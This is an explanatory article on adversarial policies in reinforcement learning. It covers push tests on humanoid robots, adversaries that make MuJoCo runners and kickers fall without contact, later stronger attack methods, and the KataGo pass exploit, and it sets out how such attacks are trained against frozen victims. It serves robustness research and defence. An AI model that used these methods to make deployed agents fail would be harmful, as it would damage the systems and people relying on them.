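# Adversarial opponents and worst-case pushes that make trained agents fail

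## Agents that return to a goal, and how an adversary tests them

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, earns a reward when things go well, and shifts toward whatever earned the reward. This method has produced robots that walk over rough terrain and programs that beat professionals at the board game Go. Researchers have also used it to build attackers. An adversarial policy, or adversary, is an agent trained to make one particular other agent, the victim, fail, using only the moves or pushes that the environment allows. Many victims that do very well on ordinary tests lose badly to an adversary. These results matter because they help show what range of situations a trained agent can handle.

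In *ADP*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a controller for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, and shoved it in simulation as it walked. Each shove instantly changed the body's velocity by 3 m/s. After a sideways shove, the errors in speed and tilt mostly died away within 1 to 1.5 seconds, and the robot kept walking. Across four push directions, it stayed up in 91.4% of trials. The success rate stayed above 80% for shoves of up to 3.5 m/s, but not at 4 m/s, the next strength they tested.

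The mechanics of such a recovery are well understood. Yan, Egle and colleagues (2026), in *AnSER*, follow a standard approach that tracks a single point,

$$\xi = x + b\,\dot{x}, \qquad b = \sqrt{\Delta z / g},$$

where $x$ is the horizontal position of the robot's centre of mass, $\dot{x}$ its velocity, $\Delta z$ its height and $g$ gravity. The point $\xi$ is roughly the spot the body is about to topple toward. It obeys $\dot{\xi} = (\xi - v)/b$, where $v$ is, on level ground, the spot at which the robot presses on the floor. So $\xi$ always runs away from $v$, and the robot steers it back by pressing on its far side, which works only while there is some foot on the far side to press with. Take a centre of mass 0.7 m up, which makes $b$ about 0.27 seconds. A shove that adds 0.3 m/s moves $\xi$ by 8 cm, and the ankles can probably deal with that. A shove that adds 1 m/s moves it 27 cm, well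 past the toes, and the robot must step. Beyond some larger shove no step comes in time.

### Basins and target sets

In 2020, Alex Flint defined an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve toward a small set of configurations from any starting point in a larger set, even when something disturbs it on the way. The small set is called the target set, and the larger one is the basin of attraction. The robot fits this definition. Its target set is steady walking, and its basin contains every combination of posture, velocity and footing from which it resumes steady walking. A ball in a valley also qualifies, but a satellite in orbit does not, because a nudge moves it to a new orbit and it stays there.

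Mathematicians who study dynamical systems call the target set an attractor, and Flint acknowledged drawing on their work. Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, similarly described a goal as an attractor far from equilibrium, a condition the system can maintain only with a continuing supply of energy.

Flint's definition describes the agent and its environment together, so the same controller can have a different basin in different surroundings. In *RecoverFormer*, Liu (2026) trained a simulated G1 to recover from pushes on an open floor, where it survived 68% of pushes at 300 newtons. With walls nearby and no further training, it survived all of them, sometimes by bracing against a wall.

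The definition lets whoever applies it decide how small the target set must be and which variables count as part of the configuration, and loose enough choices can make a leaf or a cooling metal bar count as an optimizing system. This matters less for trained agents because the task fixes the target, such as a won game or a robot on its feet. The definition's words about disturbance are redundant for a single push, because a push that leaves the system inside its basin cannot, by definition, change where it ends up. They are less clearly redundant when pushes repeat, since a robot may be pushed again before it has recovered, and a series of pushes that would each be harmless during steady walking can together move it out of the basin.

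In a small enough world, one can map part of a basin by brute force. Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026) did this in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* for Lenia, a simulated grid on which one local rule produces blobs that hold their shape as they drift. They took 5,400 snapshots of each undisturbed blob and treated the range of shapes in them as its target set. Then, at each active cell in turn, they blanked out a 3-by-3 patch of the information available to the blob's cells and recorded whether the shape came back. For a blob called Orbium, the fatal patches lay in a thin strip at the middle of its leading edge, widening toward the core. For another blob, no patch was fatal, though a few turned it into something else. A walking robot or a Go program can be disturbed in too many ways to test them all, so the search for fatal disturbances has to be selective.

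### Where a disturbance can enter

An adversary can disturb a robot's physical state, its sensor readings or its commands. Physical disturbances include shoves, slippery patches and heavier loads. A false sensor reading can make the robot fall by causing its motors to correct a tilt that is not there. Commands from a user or a navigation program set the robot's speed and heading, and a sequence of them can cause a failure even if each is reasonable on its own. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attacked a four-legged robot in all three ways. They kept the disturbances within limits drawn from field experience, because testing a 50 kg robot with a force of 10,000 newtons would be uninformative. They did not alter the joint sensor readings, because modern joint sensors are almost free of error, unlike estimates of the body's tilt.

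The remaining place to attack is through the actions of another player, who can change the shared world only by moving in it and cannot falsify what the victim's sensors record. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) uses traffic to argue for studying this kind of attack. A pedestrian can change what a self-driving car's camera records by stepping off the kerb, but cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building vanish.

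*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of more than sixty test tasks, classifies disturbances differently, by whether they affect the agent's observations, its actions or its environment. Its "actions" category covers motor commands that are executed incorrectly, which belong with the physical disturbances above. It also separates random disturbances from adversarial ones, and either kind can occur in any category.

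In a game, the same position can lead to a win against one opponent and a loss against another. A full description of the situation must therefore include the opponent's strategy as well as the board, so the victim's basin is defined partly by which opponents it can beat.

The opponents a victim met in training therefore matter. Most strong game-playing agents learn by self-play, in which an agent plays against current or earlier copies of itself. The victims that Gleave and colleagues attacked had trained this way for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. There is a reasonable argument that self-play should produce robust agents, since each copy can learn to exploit the other's weaknesses, and idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the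 other's loss, no opponent can exploit an equilibrium strategy.

Real self-play can fall short of this, partly because results can be non-transitive: A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as in rock, paper, scissors. An agent that improves against its own recent copies may be going around such a cycle. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found a cycle that included KataGo, the strongest Go program then publicly available, although some theorists had expected cycles to fade as players of games like Go grew stronger. Their adversary beat KataGo but lost to a human amateur whom KataGo would have beaten easily. This is good evidence that the adversary did not win by simply becoming better at Go than KataGo, because a player who had done so would have beaten the amateur too.

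### Freezing the victim

Adversaries nearly always train against a frozen victim, one that no longer learns. Gleave and colleagues defend this as realistic because engineers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then stop changing it. An attacker with black-box access can observe only the victim's actions. Wang and colleagues assumed gray-box access, which also lets the attacker feed the victim's neural network any input and read the output. The attacker still cannot see the network's weights, the numbers set during training.

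Freezing also makes the attacker's problem far easier. Let $s$ be the current state of the game. The adversary chooses an action $a_\alpha$, the victim chooses $a_\nu$, and the rules give the next state $s'$ with probability $T(s' \mid s, a_\alpha, a_\nu)$. While both players are learning, the odds shift under the adversary's feet: a move that wins today may lose next week from the same position. Once the victim is frozen, its choice in state $s$ is a lottery with fixed odds $\pi_\nu(a_\nu \mid s)$, and one can average over that lottery:

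$$T_\alpha(s' \mid s, a_\alpha) = \sum_{a_\nu} \pi_\nu(a_\nu \mid s)\; T(s' \mid s, a_\alpha, a_\nu).$$

The victim's action has dropped out of the left-hand side. For the adversary the victim is now part of the scenery, like gravity or the slope of the floor. The same substitution in the reward gives $R'_\alpha$, the adversary's reward with the victim's reply built in, and what remains is a Markov decision process, the ordinary one-player problem that reinforcement learning exists to solve. The adversary looks for the policy that maximises the expected value of

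$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R'_\alpha\big(s_t, a_{\alpha,t}, s_{t+1}\big),$$

where $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. (If the victim has a memory, its contents belong in $s$ as well, and the adversary has to manage without seeing them.)

The attacker can play many games and keep what works, so it needs only black-box access and never has to write down $T_\alpha$. Gray-box access helps when the adversary looks ahead before moving, as Go programs do, because its search can use the victim's own likely replies instead of guesses. The same reduction also covers a walking robot, with a push or a false sensor reading in place of $a_\alpha$, because the argument doesn't require the opponent to be a player.

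### How much an adversary proves

Game theorists have a measure for the weakness an adversary is looking for. Write $v(\pi, \sigma)$ for the average result of an agent with policy $\pi$ against an opponent with policy $\sigma$, and $v^*$ for the result that perfect play guarantees. The exploitability of $\pi$ is

$$\mathrm{expl}(\pi) = v^* - \min_{\sigma} v(\pi, \sigma).$$

The policy $\sigma$ that achieves the minimum is the best response. Suppose a frozen player of rock-paper-scissors shows rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss. The best response is to show paper every time, which wins 40% of rounds and loses 30%, so the player averages −0.1. Perfect play guarantees an average of 0, so the player's exploitability is 0.1.

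Now suppose the adversary's training had gone badly and it had settled on always showing rock. It would break even, and a careless reader would conclude that the player had no weakness. In general, for any adversary $\alpha$ that anyone actually trains,

$$v^* - v(\pi, \alpha) \le \mathrm{expl}(\pi),$$

because $\alpha$ can at most equal the best response. A successful attack therefore proves that the exploitability is at least so large, and a failed attack proves next to nothing. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, measured the gap in games where the true figure is available. Their learned adversary, using a neural network, recovered 86% of the exploitability of a random player in Leduc poker, a toy version of the game. In a much larger poker game, against a player that always calls, it recovered 69%. Go has around $10^{170}$ decision points, so the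 exact calculation is out of the question there and a lower bound is all anyone has.

Exploitability is also a coarse measure. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns. They suggest looking at how hard the exploit is to learn, and Wang and colleagues reported how much training their adversary needed alongside its win rate. Taking training into account also rules out the trivial "attack" of training a stronger player for longer.

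### Average success and worst-case success

Most published success rates are averages over random tests, and an average can be far from the worst case. Suppose a tester can push a robot from any of 36 directions at any of 50 moments in its stride, always with the same force, which makes 1,800 possible pushes. The robot survives all but three of them, so its average success rate under random pushes is 99.8%. If the tester tries 200 random pushes, the number Liu used at each level of force, there is a 72% chance that the robot survives them all. Its worst-case success rate is still zero, because an adversary that has found one of the three bad pushes can use it every time.

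A tester could try all 1,800 possible pushes, but ten pushes in a row give about $10^{32}$ sequences, and random sampling will miss almost any rare failure. A learning adversary has an advantage if pushes close to a bad one make the robot lurch further than usual, because it can use the size of the lurch to guide its search.

Random pushes in training have the same problem. Domain randomization, the usual way to make robots robust, randomly varies the physics, noise and pushes during training so that the controller learns to handle conditions it has not met. In the example, one random push in 600 makes the robot fall, which provides little training signal for fixing the fault.

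A worst case is the worst within some set of permitted disturbances, so a result of zero means little without knowing what the adversary was allowed to do. It also helps to know whether the victim fails against any unfamiliar opponent. Gleave and colleagues checked this with two control opponents, one that moved at random and one that lay limp. If a victim beats both but loses to the adversary, its weakness is more specific than a general failure against unfamiliar opponents.

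## Simulated humanoids beaten by opponents that barely play

The random and limp opponents were controls in the experiment that started this line of research. Gleave and colleagues took eleven game-playing agents that a team at OpenAI had released in 2018, froze them, and trained an adversary against each one. The agents control simulated bodies in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and play four games:

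- In *Kick and Defend*, a humanoid kicker takes a penalty against a humanoid goalie. The kicker wins if the ball goes between the posts. Otherwise the goalie wins, provided it has stayed close to the goal.
- In *You Shall Not Pass*, a runner and a blocker start face to face. The runner wins by reaching a finish line behind the blocker, and the blocker wins if that doesn't happen.
- In *Sumo Humans*, two humanoids meet in a round arena, and a player wins by still standing after the other has fallen.
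- *Sumo Ants* is the same contest between four-legged bodies.

Each agent receives the positions, velocities and contact forces of its own joints, plus the positions of its opponent's joints, but no camera images. An opponent that never touches the victim or the ball can therefore affect the victim only through those joint positions.

The victims had learned by self-play against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents. Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary from a random network for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of what its victim had received. The adversary earned a reward only when a game ended, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw, so it got no credit for blocking, staying upright or disrupting the victim. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard learning algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy. Training one adversary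 took about eight hours on four processor cores.

Gleave did not expect this to work. A beginner that loses every game gets the same negative reward whatever it does, so it has nothing to learn from. In an interview with podcast host Daniel Filan, Gleave credited a co-author, Michael Dennis, who had been stubborn enough to keep trying.

### A blocker that never stands up

In *You Shall Not Pass*, the adversary won 86% of its games, while the normal blocker, which had trained alongside the runner for hundreds of millions of steps, won 47%. The adversary never stood up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell without any contact between them. The adversarial goalies in *Kick and Defend* similarly wriggled on the ground while the kicker missed or toppled, and they beat most of their victims more often than the normal goalies did.

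Both games suit this kind of attack because the blocker and the goalie win by default if the victim malfunctions. The team also tried training adversarial kickers early in the project, but had less success and did not try again after improving the method. Gleave suspects that such kickers exist but are harder to find, since a kicker would have to disable the goalie and then get up and score.

In the sumo games, the adversary can't simply fall over, because a player that falls loses. It learned instead to kneel stably in the centre of the ring. One of the three humanoid victims fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two, the adversary won 62% and 45% of games, fewer than the best normal opponents did. The adversaries in *Sumo Ants* did poorly.

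For each victim, Gleave and colleagues trained five adversaries from different random starting points and reported the best, which they tested over 1,000 games. In *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Guo and colleagues repeated the attack on the runner from eight starting points and found an average win rate of just over 50%. So a typical training run produces a blocker about as good as the normal one, and an occasional run produces a much stronger one. An attacker can discard failed runs, so the best run is the right lower bound on exploitability. The average is a better guide to how easy the weakness is to find, and by that measure the attack looks less reliable than the 86% suggests.

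### Blinding the victim

The adversarial blocker on the ground might win by getting in the runner's way. To test this, Gleave and colleagues blinded the runner by replacing only the opponent's joint positions in its input with fixed values typical of the start of a game. The blinded runner beat the adversary 99% of the time. Against the normal blocker, which does get in the way, it did much worse than when it could see its opponent.

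| Blocker | Its wins against the normal runner | Its wins against the blinded runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | about 1% |

In the study's most convincing result, the runner crosses the line almost every time once it cannot see what the adversary is doing, even though its network weights and body are unchanged. The adversary must therefore win through the runner's observations. Those observations are accurate, since the adversary really is lying in that position.

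An ideal reasoner never does worse with more information, because it can ignore whatever doesn't help. The runner plainly can't, since seeing its opponent helps it against a normal blocker but badly hurts it against the adversary.

Gleave and colleagues call this relationship non-transitive. The table shows that neither blocker is better in general, although it contains no literal cycle of results because two blockers never play each other. It also suggests a crude defence. Suppose the runner decides at random before each game whether to look at the blocker, and looks with probability $p$. The normal blocker then wins a fraction $0.47p + 0.78(1-p)$ of games, and the adversary wins $0.86p + 0.01(1-p)$. At $p \approx 0.66$, each wins about 57%. A runner that did not look in about a third of its games would therefore cut its worst loss rate against these two blockers from 86% to 57% without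 retraining. A new adversary trained against that mixture might win more than 57%.

*Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) repeated the blinding test and found that blinding helped the victim much more in some games than in others. The team trained adversaries by Gleave's method and counted how often the victim won or drew. Blinding raised that figure from 48% to 97% in *You Shall Not Pass* and from 45% to 97% in *Kick and Defend*, but only from 65% to 68% in *Sumo Humans* and from 91% to 95% in *Sumo Ants*. The kneeling wrestler seems to succeed mostly because it is hard to knock over, which is closer to ordinary good play.

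Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022), in *Imitating Opponent to Win*, tried the reverse and blinded the adversary. In *You Shall Not Pass*, the normal blocker's win rate fell from 38% to 1%, as one would expect of a player that has to intercept a runner. The win rate of an adversary trained by Gleave's method fell only from 56% to 48%. This adversary hardly needs to know where the runner is, so it must be carrying out something close to a fixed routine. The runner therefore loses to a particular sequence of poses, almost regardless of how it responds. In *Kick and Defend*, every win rate was identical with and without sight, even for the normal goalie, which makes it doubtful that the blinding had any effect there.

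### Is it enough to be strange?

The victims had never seen an opponent writhing on the floor, but random and limp opponents won less than 1% of the time in *You Shall Not Pass* and both sumo games. The runner gets past a body that lies still or thrashes at random, and fails only when the body moves in certain ways. In the previous section's terms, its basin covers a wide range of opponents it never met in training, but not those that move in these ways.

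In *Kick and Defend*, however, the random and limp goalies won as many as 30% to 50% of games. Gleave and colleagues fairly conclude that most of their victims are robust to opponents that are merely strange, but the kickers look like an exception. Bad aim probably doesn't explain their losses, since Guo and colleagues' blinded victim almost never lost to a goalie on the ground. More likely, seeing any odd goalie disrupts these kickers somewhat, and seeing the adversary disrupts them more.

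Gleave and colleagues also recorded the output of all 128 units in the hidden layers of the victim's policy network over 20,000 time steps of play. They fitted a Gaussian mixture to the recordings from games against one normal opponent. This statistical model assigns a probability to each pattern of activity, and they used it to compute how probable the patterns were when the victim faced other opponents. The adversary produced the least probable patterns. In *Kick and Defend* and *You Shall Not Pass*, unfamiliar normal opponents produced patterns nearly as probable as those from the original opponent.

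Unusual network activity accompanies the failures but isn't enough to cause them. The random opponent's patterns were only slightly more probable than the adversary's, yet the random opponent almost never beats the runner. In *Sumo Humans*, unfamiliar normal opponents produced patterns as improbable as the random opponent's. A two-dimensional map of the same kind of data for one of the kickers showed the adversary's patterns scattered more widely than the random opponent's, so the adversary does not seem to work by holding the network in one peculiar state.

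Gleave told Filan his guess about the mechanism. A kicker may learn to predict the direction of a goalie's dive from the way its limbs point, and adjust its step accordingly. An adversary that pushes its limbs to an extreme could then provoke an adjustment so large that the kicker loses its balance. This fits the blinding result, but Gleave acknowledged that nobody on the team had traced the mechanism through the network.

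### Fifteen dimensions against twenty-four

Researchers have argued that image classifiers become easier to fool as their number of inputs grows. Gleave and colleagues proposed that a game-playing agent likewise becomes more vulnerable as an adversary controls more of the numbers in its observation. The adversary's joint positions supply 24 of these numbers when it is a humanoid wrestler and 15 when it is an ant.

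A rough calculation shows why the difference could matter. Divide each number into low, middle and high. Fifteen numbers then allow $3^{15}$, or about 14 million, combinations, and 24 allow $3^{24}$, or about 280 billion. A victim that trains for a billion steps could in principle meet every one of the 14 million many times over. It could meet less than half a percent of the 280 billion. (The real situation is messier, because the physics forbids many poses and self-play visits only a few of the rest.)

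The adversaries did much worse in *Sumo Ants* than in *Sumo Humans*, as the hypothesis predicts, but the two games differ in much more than the number of joints. An ant has four legs and a low centre of mass, and Gleave pointed out to Filan that it stays upright under almost any constant effort at its joints, whereas a humanoid always has to balance. This makes ants poor targets for an attack that works by making victims fall over. Filan suggested matching an ant adversary against a humanoid victim, which would keep the victim equally unsteady while reducing what the adversary controls. Gleave liked the idea but had no such victim available because he had used only OpenAI's trained agents.

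Sumo is also a poor game for testing this hypothesis, which concerns what an adversary can do through the victim's observations. Guo and colleagues found that removing those observations made little difference in sumo, so the supposed mechanism has little effect there. The hypothesis may well be right, but a comparison of two bodies in this one game is weak evidence for it.

### Were the victims just bad players?

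Gleave conceded to Filan that the simulated kickers are decent but not excellent. OpenAI's agents were the best available for these games at the time, but that did not require great skill. If they were simply poor players, we could learn little from their defeat about good agents.

Some evidence goes against this. The OpenAI team had applied random forces to one of the victims during play, and it proved quite robust to them. The runner wins slightly more than half its games against an equally trained blocker, and more than 99% against blockers that move randomly or stay limp. Its blinded version shows that it has the skill to get past the adversary.

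More training of the same kind would probably not have helped either. Gleave and colleagues tried starting the attack from a normal opponent, which already wins many of its games, instead of from a random network, but the opponent did not improve. Self-play had brought the two players to a local equilibrium, where neither gains from a small change in its policy. The adversary's strategy was very different from normal play, and many of the strategies in between were worse than normal play, so only the search that started from a random network found it. Two self-play partners can thus keep the same weakness indefinitely, since neither learns to exploit it.

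Gleave also expressed some sympathy for the victims, saying that a human chess player with amnesia who faced the same opponent over and over would probably fall for some reliable trick eventually. That is a fair point, but the trick works just as well against a victim that no longer learns.

These games don't show whether the attack works on a player that is excellent by human standards and looks ahead before it moves. Gleave thought at the time that looking ahead would make the attack much harder, since the adversary would have to fool a victim that had already seen the consequences of a stupid move. The attack on KataGo later tested this.

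### Retraining the runner, and attacking it again

The obvious remedy is to train the victim against the adversary that beats it. Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, describes training the victim for another 20 million time steps, as many as the adversary had, with half the games against the adversary and half against a normal opponent. The team also trained a version against the adversary alone.

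Either way, the adversary's win rate against the runner fell from 87% to around 10%. (Gleave and colleagues give the starting figure as 86% or 87%, and the normal blocker's as 47% or 48%.) However, the runner that had practised only against the adversary forgot how to deal with a normal blocker, because nothing in its new training rewarded it for getting around an opponent on its feet. The runner with mixed practice kept most of this skill, losing 57% of games to the normal blocker compared with 48% before. A runner that shuts its eyes at random also loses 57% of those games, but retraining has the added benefit of reducing losses to the adversary to around 10%.

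Gleave and colleagues then froze the retrained runners and repeated the attack from the beginning. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had against the original runner, so the defence did not lower the win rate of a fresh attack.

The first adversary makes the runner fall without touching it, while the new ones win by lying flat on the ground and tripping it. Gleave and colleagues take this change as a sign that the retrained runners are meaningfully more robust, because confusing them is no longer enough. This reading has some merit, since tripping the runner is at least a form of blocking. But the new adversaries also beat the original runner, so it was most likely vulnerable to tripping from the start, and the first search stopped before finding that weakness because it had already found another. Retraining fixed one of at least two separate weaknesses in the original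 runner.

Gleave and colleagues did not test whether a few more rounds would have closed the rest of the gap. They recommended repeating the cycle with a growing pool of opponents, an approach that the developers of StarCraft II agents took much further.

### Stronger searches in the same games

Since 2021, several groups have tried to improve the attack, mostly by giving the adversary more feedback than the final result. Wu and colleagues trained two extra networks to predict the victim's next observation and next action. The adversary's training then favors moves that change the victim's action a lot but its observation only a little. The weight on this goal varies with how much the victim's choice depends on the adversary at each moment. This raised the average win rate in *You Shall Not Pass* from about 50% to 60%. With a constant weight the advantage disappeared, and with random weights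 the win rate dropped to about 40%, so the gain comes largely from timing these moves well.

Guo and colleagues trained their adversary to maximise its own expected reward minus the victim's. Many games give rewards along the way, for things like gathering resources, and an adversary can collect those without harming the victim. In StarCraft II, where such rewards are plentiful, their adversary won 98% of games, compared with 31% for Gleave's method. Bui and colleagues added an imitator, a network that learns to copy the victim and predicts its next action for the adversary. They then ran all three methods against the same victims. The table gives the opponent's wins, with wins and draws together in brackets.

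| Game | Normal opponent | Gleave's method | Guo's method | Bui's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 28% (29%) | 48% (49%) | 80% (80%) | 89% (90%) |
| You Shall Not Pass | 38% (38%) | 56% (56%) | 68% (68%) | 67% (67%) |
| Sumo Humans | 7% (7%) | 22% (61%) | 36% (77%) | 72% (87%) |
| Sumo Ants | 39% (56%) | 10% (41%) | 2% (81%) | 3% (80%) |

The *Kick and Defend* row shows that a lower bound can be far below the true value. Using only Gleave's method, one would have estimated the opponent's best result at 48%, but it was at least 89%.

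The sumo rows need more careful reading because they use OpenAI's original rules, under which a player that falls before its opponent has touched it gets a draw. Gleave and colleagues had dropped that rule so that an adversary could win without contact, which probably explains why their method wins less often here than in their own tests. In *Sumo Ants*, the later adversaries learned to throw themselves to the ground immediately to get the draw. Guo and colleagues correctly describe this as exploiting an unfair rule. The tactic denies the victim a win through a flaw in the game, so it isn't evidence of how the victim handles difficult situations.

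These groups also retrained their victims, and the protection did not always carry over to a different adversary. In Guo and colleagues' StarCraft II test, a victim that had practised against an adversary from Gleave's method avoided defeat in 87% of games against that adversary, but in only 4% against the stronger one. Practice against the stronger adversary protected against both, with the victim avoiding defeat in 89% and 99% of games. The same retraining raised the victim's wins against ordinary opponents from 46% to 83%, so the original must have been a weak player, and its 98% loss rate deserves less weight than it first seems to. In *You Shall Not Pass*, mixed practice left the victim's results against ordinary opponents almost unchanged.

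Bui and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Kick and Defend*. Against their adversary, the original victim won 10% of games, a victim retrained against Gleave's method won 31%, and one retrained against their own method won 91%. All these tests used adversaries that had learned to beat the original victim, so they measure whether retraining works against known attacks. This is an easier test than the one Gleave and colleagues' retrained runners failed, which used new adversaries trained against them.

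### Work of 2025 and 2026

*Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the adversary's reward. GPT-4o proposes four reward formulas, an adversary trains briefly on each, and GPT-4o picks the best and revises it. Four rounds of this were enough. For *Sumo Humans*, theresulting formula rewards balance early in training and aggression later. After a final training stage focused on the victim's most vulnerable moments, the adversaries won 85% of games in *You Shall Not Pass* and 91% in *Kick and Defend*, compared with 51% and 68% for Gleave's method. In three highway-driving tasks, the success rate rose from around 30% to between 54% and 60%.

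To check that they had identified the vulnerable moments correctly, Jiang and colleagues forced victims to take random actions. In *Kick and Defend*, victims failed 48% of the time without forced actions, 51% when the actions came at random moments, and 83% when the same number came at the selected moments. The other five tasks gave similar results. These victims recover from most of their own mistakes, which suggests that for most of a game they are well within the range of states from which they can recover. At a few moments they are close to the limit of that range, and a tester who chose moments at random would hardly notice.

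These adversaries all take part in the victim's game, but Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained bystanders, which belong to neither side and have no role in the victim's task, in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A bystander can't see the victim's rewards, so it learns from visible signs of trouble, such as damage to the victim or delay in its task. A network with memory estimates these from the part of the scene the bystander can observe. The bystanders cut the victims' win rate by 87% to 96% on four StarCraft II battle maps, and by 80% and 40% in two driving scenarios. Unlike the test that blinded the runner, these results don't separate confusion from obstruction, because a bystander rewarded for delay may simply be standing in the road.

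*When Actions Disappear* (2026) describes an adversary in small poker games that learns which of a self-play agent's available actions to remove. The adversary does not move in the shared world, and no ordinary opponent can remove actions, so the attack belongs with faults in the victim's own controls, such as a motor that stops responding.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test much closer to the original one, on agents that play the fighting game Street Fighter. An exploiter trained with PPO against each frozen agent until the exploiter stopped improving, and its success rate was used to estimate how exploitable the agent was. Agents that had practised against a population of opponents were harder to exploit than one that had learned in single-player mode, but exploiters could still beat them.

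## KataGo: two ways to beat a superhuman Go program

Unlike the simulated runners and kickers, KataGo beats top professionals in ordinary games and can examine thousands of continuations before it moves. Wang and colleagues chose to attack it because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

### The rules of Go that matter here

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board.

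A group is permanently safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes. The opponent would have to fill both to capture the group, but a stone placed in either would have no liberties and could not stay there. Players call a group alive if its owner can always save it, and dead if the opponent can always capture it, even while its stones are still on the board.

A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Each player then scores a point for every stone they have on the board and every empty point that only their stones surround. White gets 6.5 extra points for moving second. Before counting, human players agree on which stones are dead and remove them. If they can't agree, they keep playing.

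Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, a standard set for computer Go, players skip this negotiation. Every stone left on the board counts as alive, and an empty region that touches both colours counts for neither player. A few doomed black stones scattered through a large white area can therefore keep White from scoring any of the empty points in it. KataGo uses a slightly more lenient version, which first removes the opponent's stones from territory so secure that its owner could pass forever without losing it.

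### How KataGo chooses a move

David Wu, a computer scientist, released KataGo in 2019. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible next move (the policy) and an estimate of the chance of winning (the value). Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is about as strong as a weak professional when it plays from the policy alone.

Normally KataGo also searches. It builds a tree of possible continuations by walking forward from the current position again and again. At each of its own turns along the way, it takes the move $c$ with the highest value of

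$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\,\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{N-1}}{1+n(c)}.$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average value estimate of the positions already examined after move $c$, $\pi(c)$ is the policy's probability for $c$, $N$ is the number of positions examined from this point on, $n(c)$ is the number of those that follow $c$, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The first term favours moves with high value estimates, and the second favours moves that the policy rates as likely but the search has examined little. At the opponent's turns, KataGo applies the same rule from the opponent's side. Each walk ends by adding one position to the tree, which counts as one visit. After the last walk, KataGo usually plays the move it has examined most.

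This procedure would play perfectly with unlimited visits, but with a limited number it depends on the network's value estimates at the ends of the walks. If the network misjudges all of those positions in the same direction, averaging thousands of estimates doesn't correct the error.

KataGo learned by playing about 57 million games against itself. Training adjusts the policy toward the moves that the search picks and the value toward the actual winner, so the network gradually learns what the search finds. Wang and colleagues estimate that this took at least 15,881 GPU-days (days of computation on one Nvidia V100 processor).

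### An adversary that asks the victim for its replies

As in the humanoid experiments, the attack on KataGo trains a randomly initialised adversary against a frozen victim, but the adversary learns by a method close to KataGo's own. It plays against KataGo instead of itself, and it learns only from its own turns, because also training on KataGo's turns would teach it to copy KataGo.

The adversary's search also uses its gray-box access to KataGo. When it is KataGo's turn in a simulated position, the search runs KataGo's network and samples a move from KataGo's policy instead of the adversary's own. This model is exact if KataGo plays without search, but it underestimates KataGo's strength when KataGo uses search.

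Wang and colleagues also built a version that runs KataGo's full search at each of those positions. If the victim used 4,096 visits and the adversary 600, this version would need nearly 2.5 million visits per move, so they used the faster version for nearly everything.

Because a random network loses every game against KataGo, the team used a curriculum, a series of gradually harder opponents. KataGo's developers publish its whole training history, so the adversary could start against an early, weak network and move up whenever it won more than half its games. Once the adversary reached the strongest network, the curriculum began raising that network's number of visits, and the adversary had to win 75% of games to advance. KataGo's training method also helps, because the network learns to predict things such as who will own each point at the end, which it can learn from lost games as well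 as won ones.

### Getting KataGo to pass

The first adversary trained this way won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took 20.4 GPU-days, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo.

The adversary builds up one corner and lets KataGo take the rest of the board. It then places some stones in KataGo's area that KataGo could easily capture, and passes. KataGo passes too, which ends the game. Those stones count as alive, so most of KataGo's empty points score nothing and the adversary wins.

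Wang and colleagues looked at 250 of these games. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them, and won the three in which it did not pass. After its final move, its estimated chance of winning was always above 99.5%, and on average it predicted a win by about 135 points, although it was one move away from losing by 86.

Much simpler opponents could also beat the bare network. A scripted player that put stones at random around the edge of the board won 45% of its games as White against the strongest KataGo network, mostly because White gets 6.5 bonus points. An earlier KataGo network lost every game to a player that chose legal moves at random. The simulated runner almost never lost to a random opponent, so the bare Go networks were less robust in this respect.

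Even four visits of search are enough for KataGo to resist the scripted players well. At eight visits, the trained adversary's win rate falls to 15%, or 88% if the adversary models KataGo's search exactly. At 32 visits, the attack no longer works. KataGo can avoid the mistake just by examining what happens if it passes and its opponent passes too.

### Is that a real win?

Wang, Gleave and colleagues presented the pass attack in *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* at a workshop in 2022, and Go players objected at once. In the online discussion *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, several pointed out that any human would call the adversary's scattered stones dead and give KataGo the game. On this view, KataGo played correctly and lost because of a quirk of computer scoring that nobody had designed it to handle.

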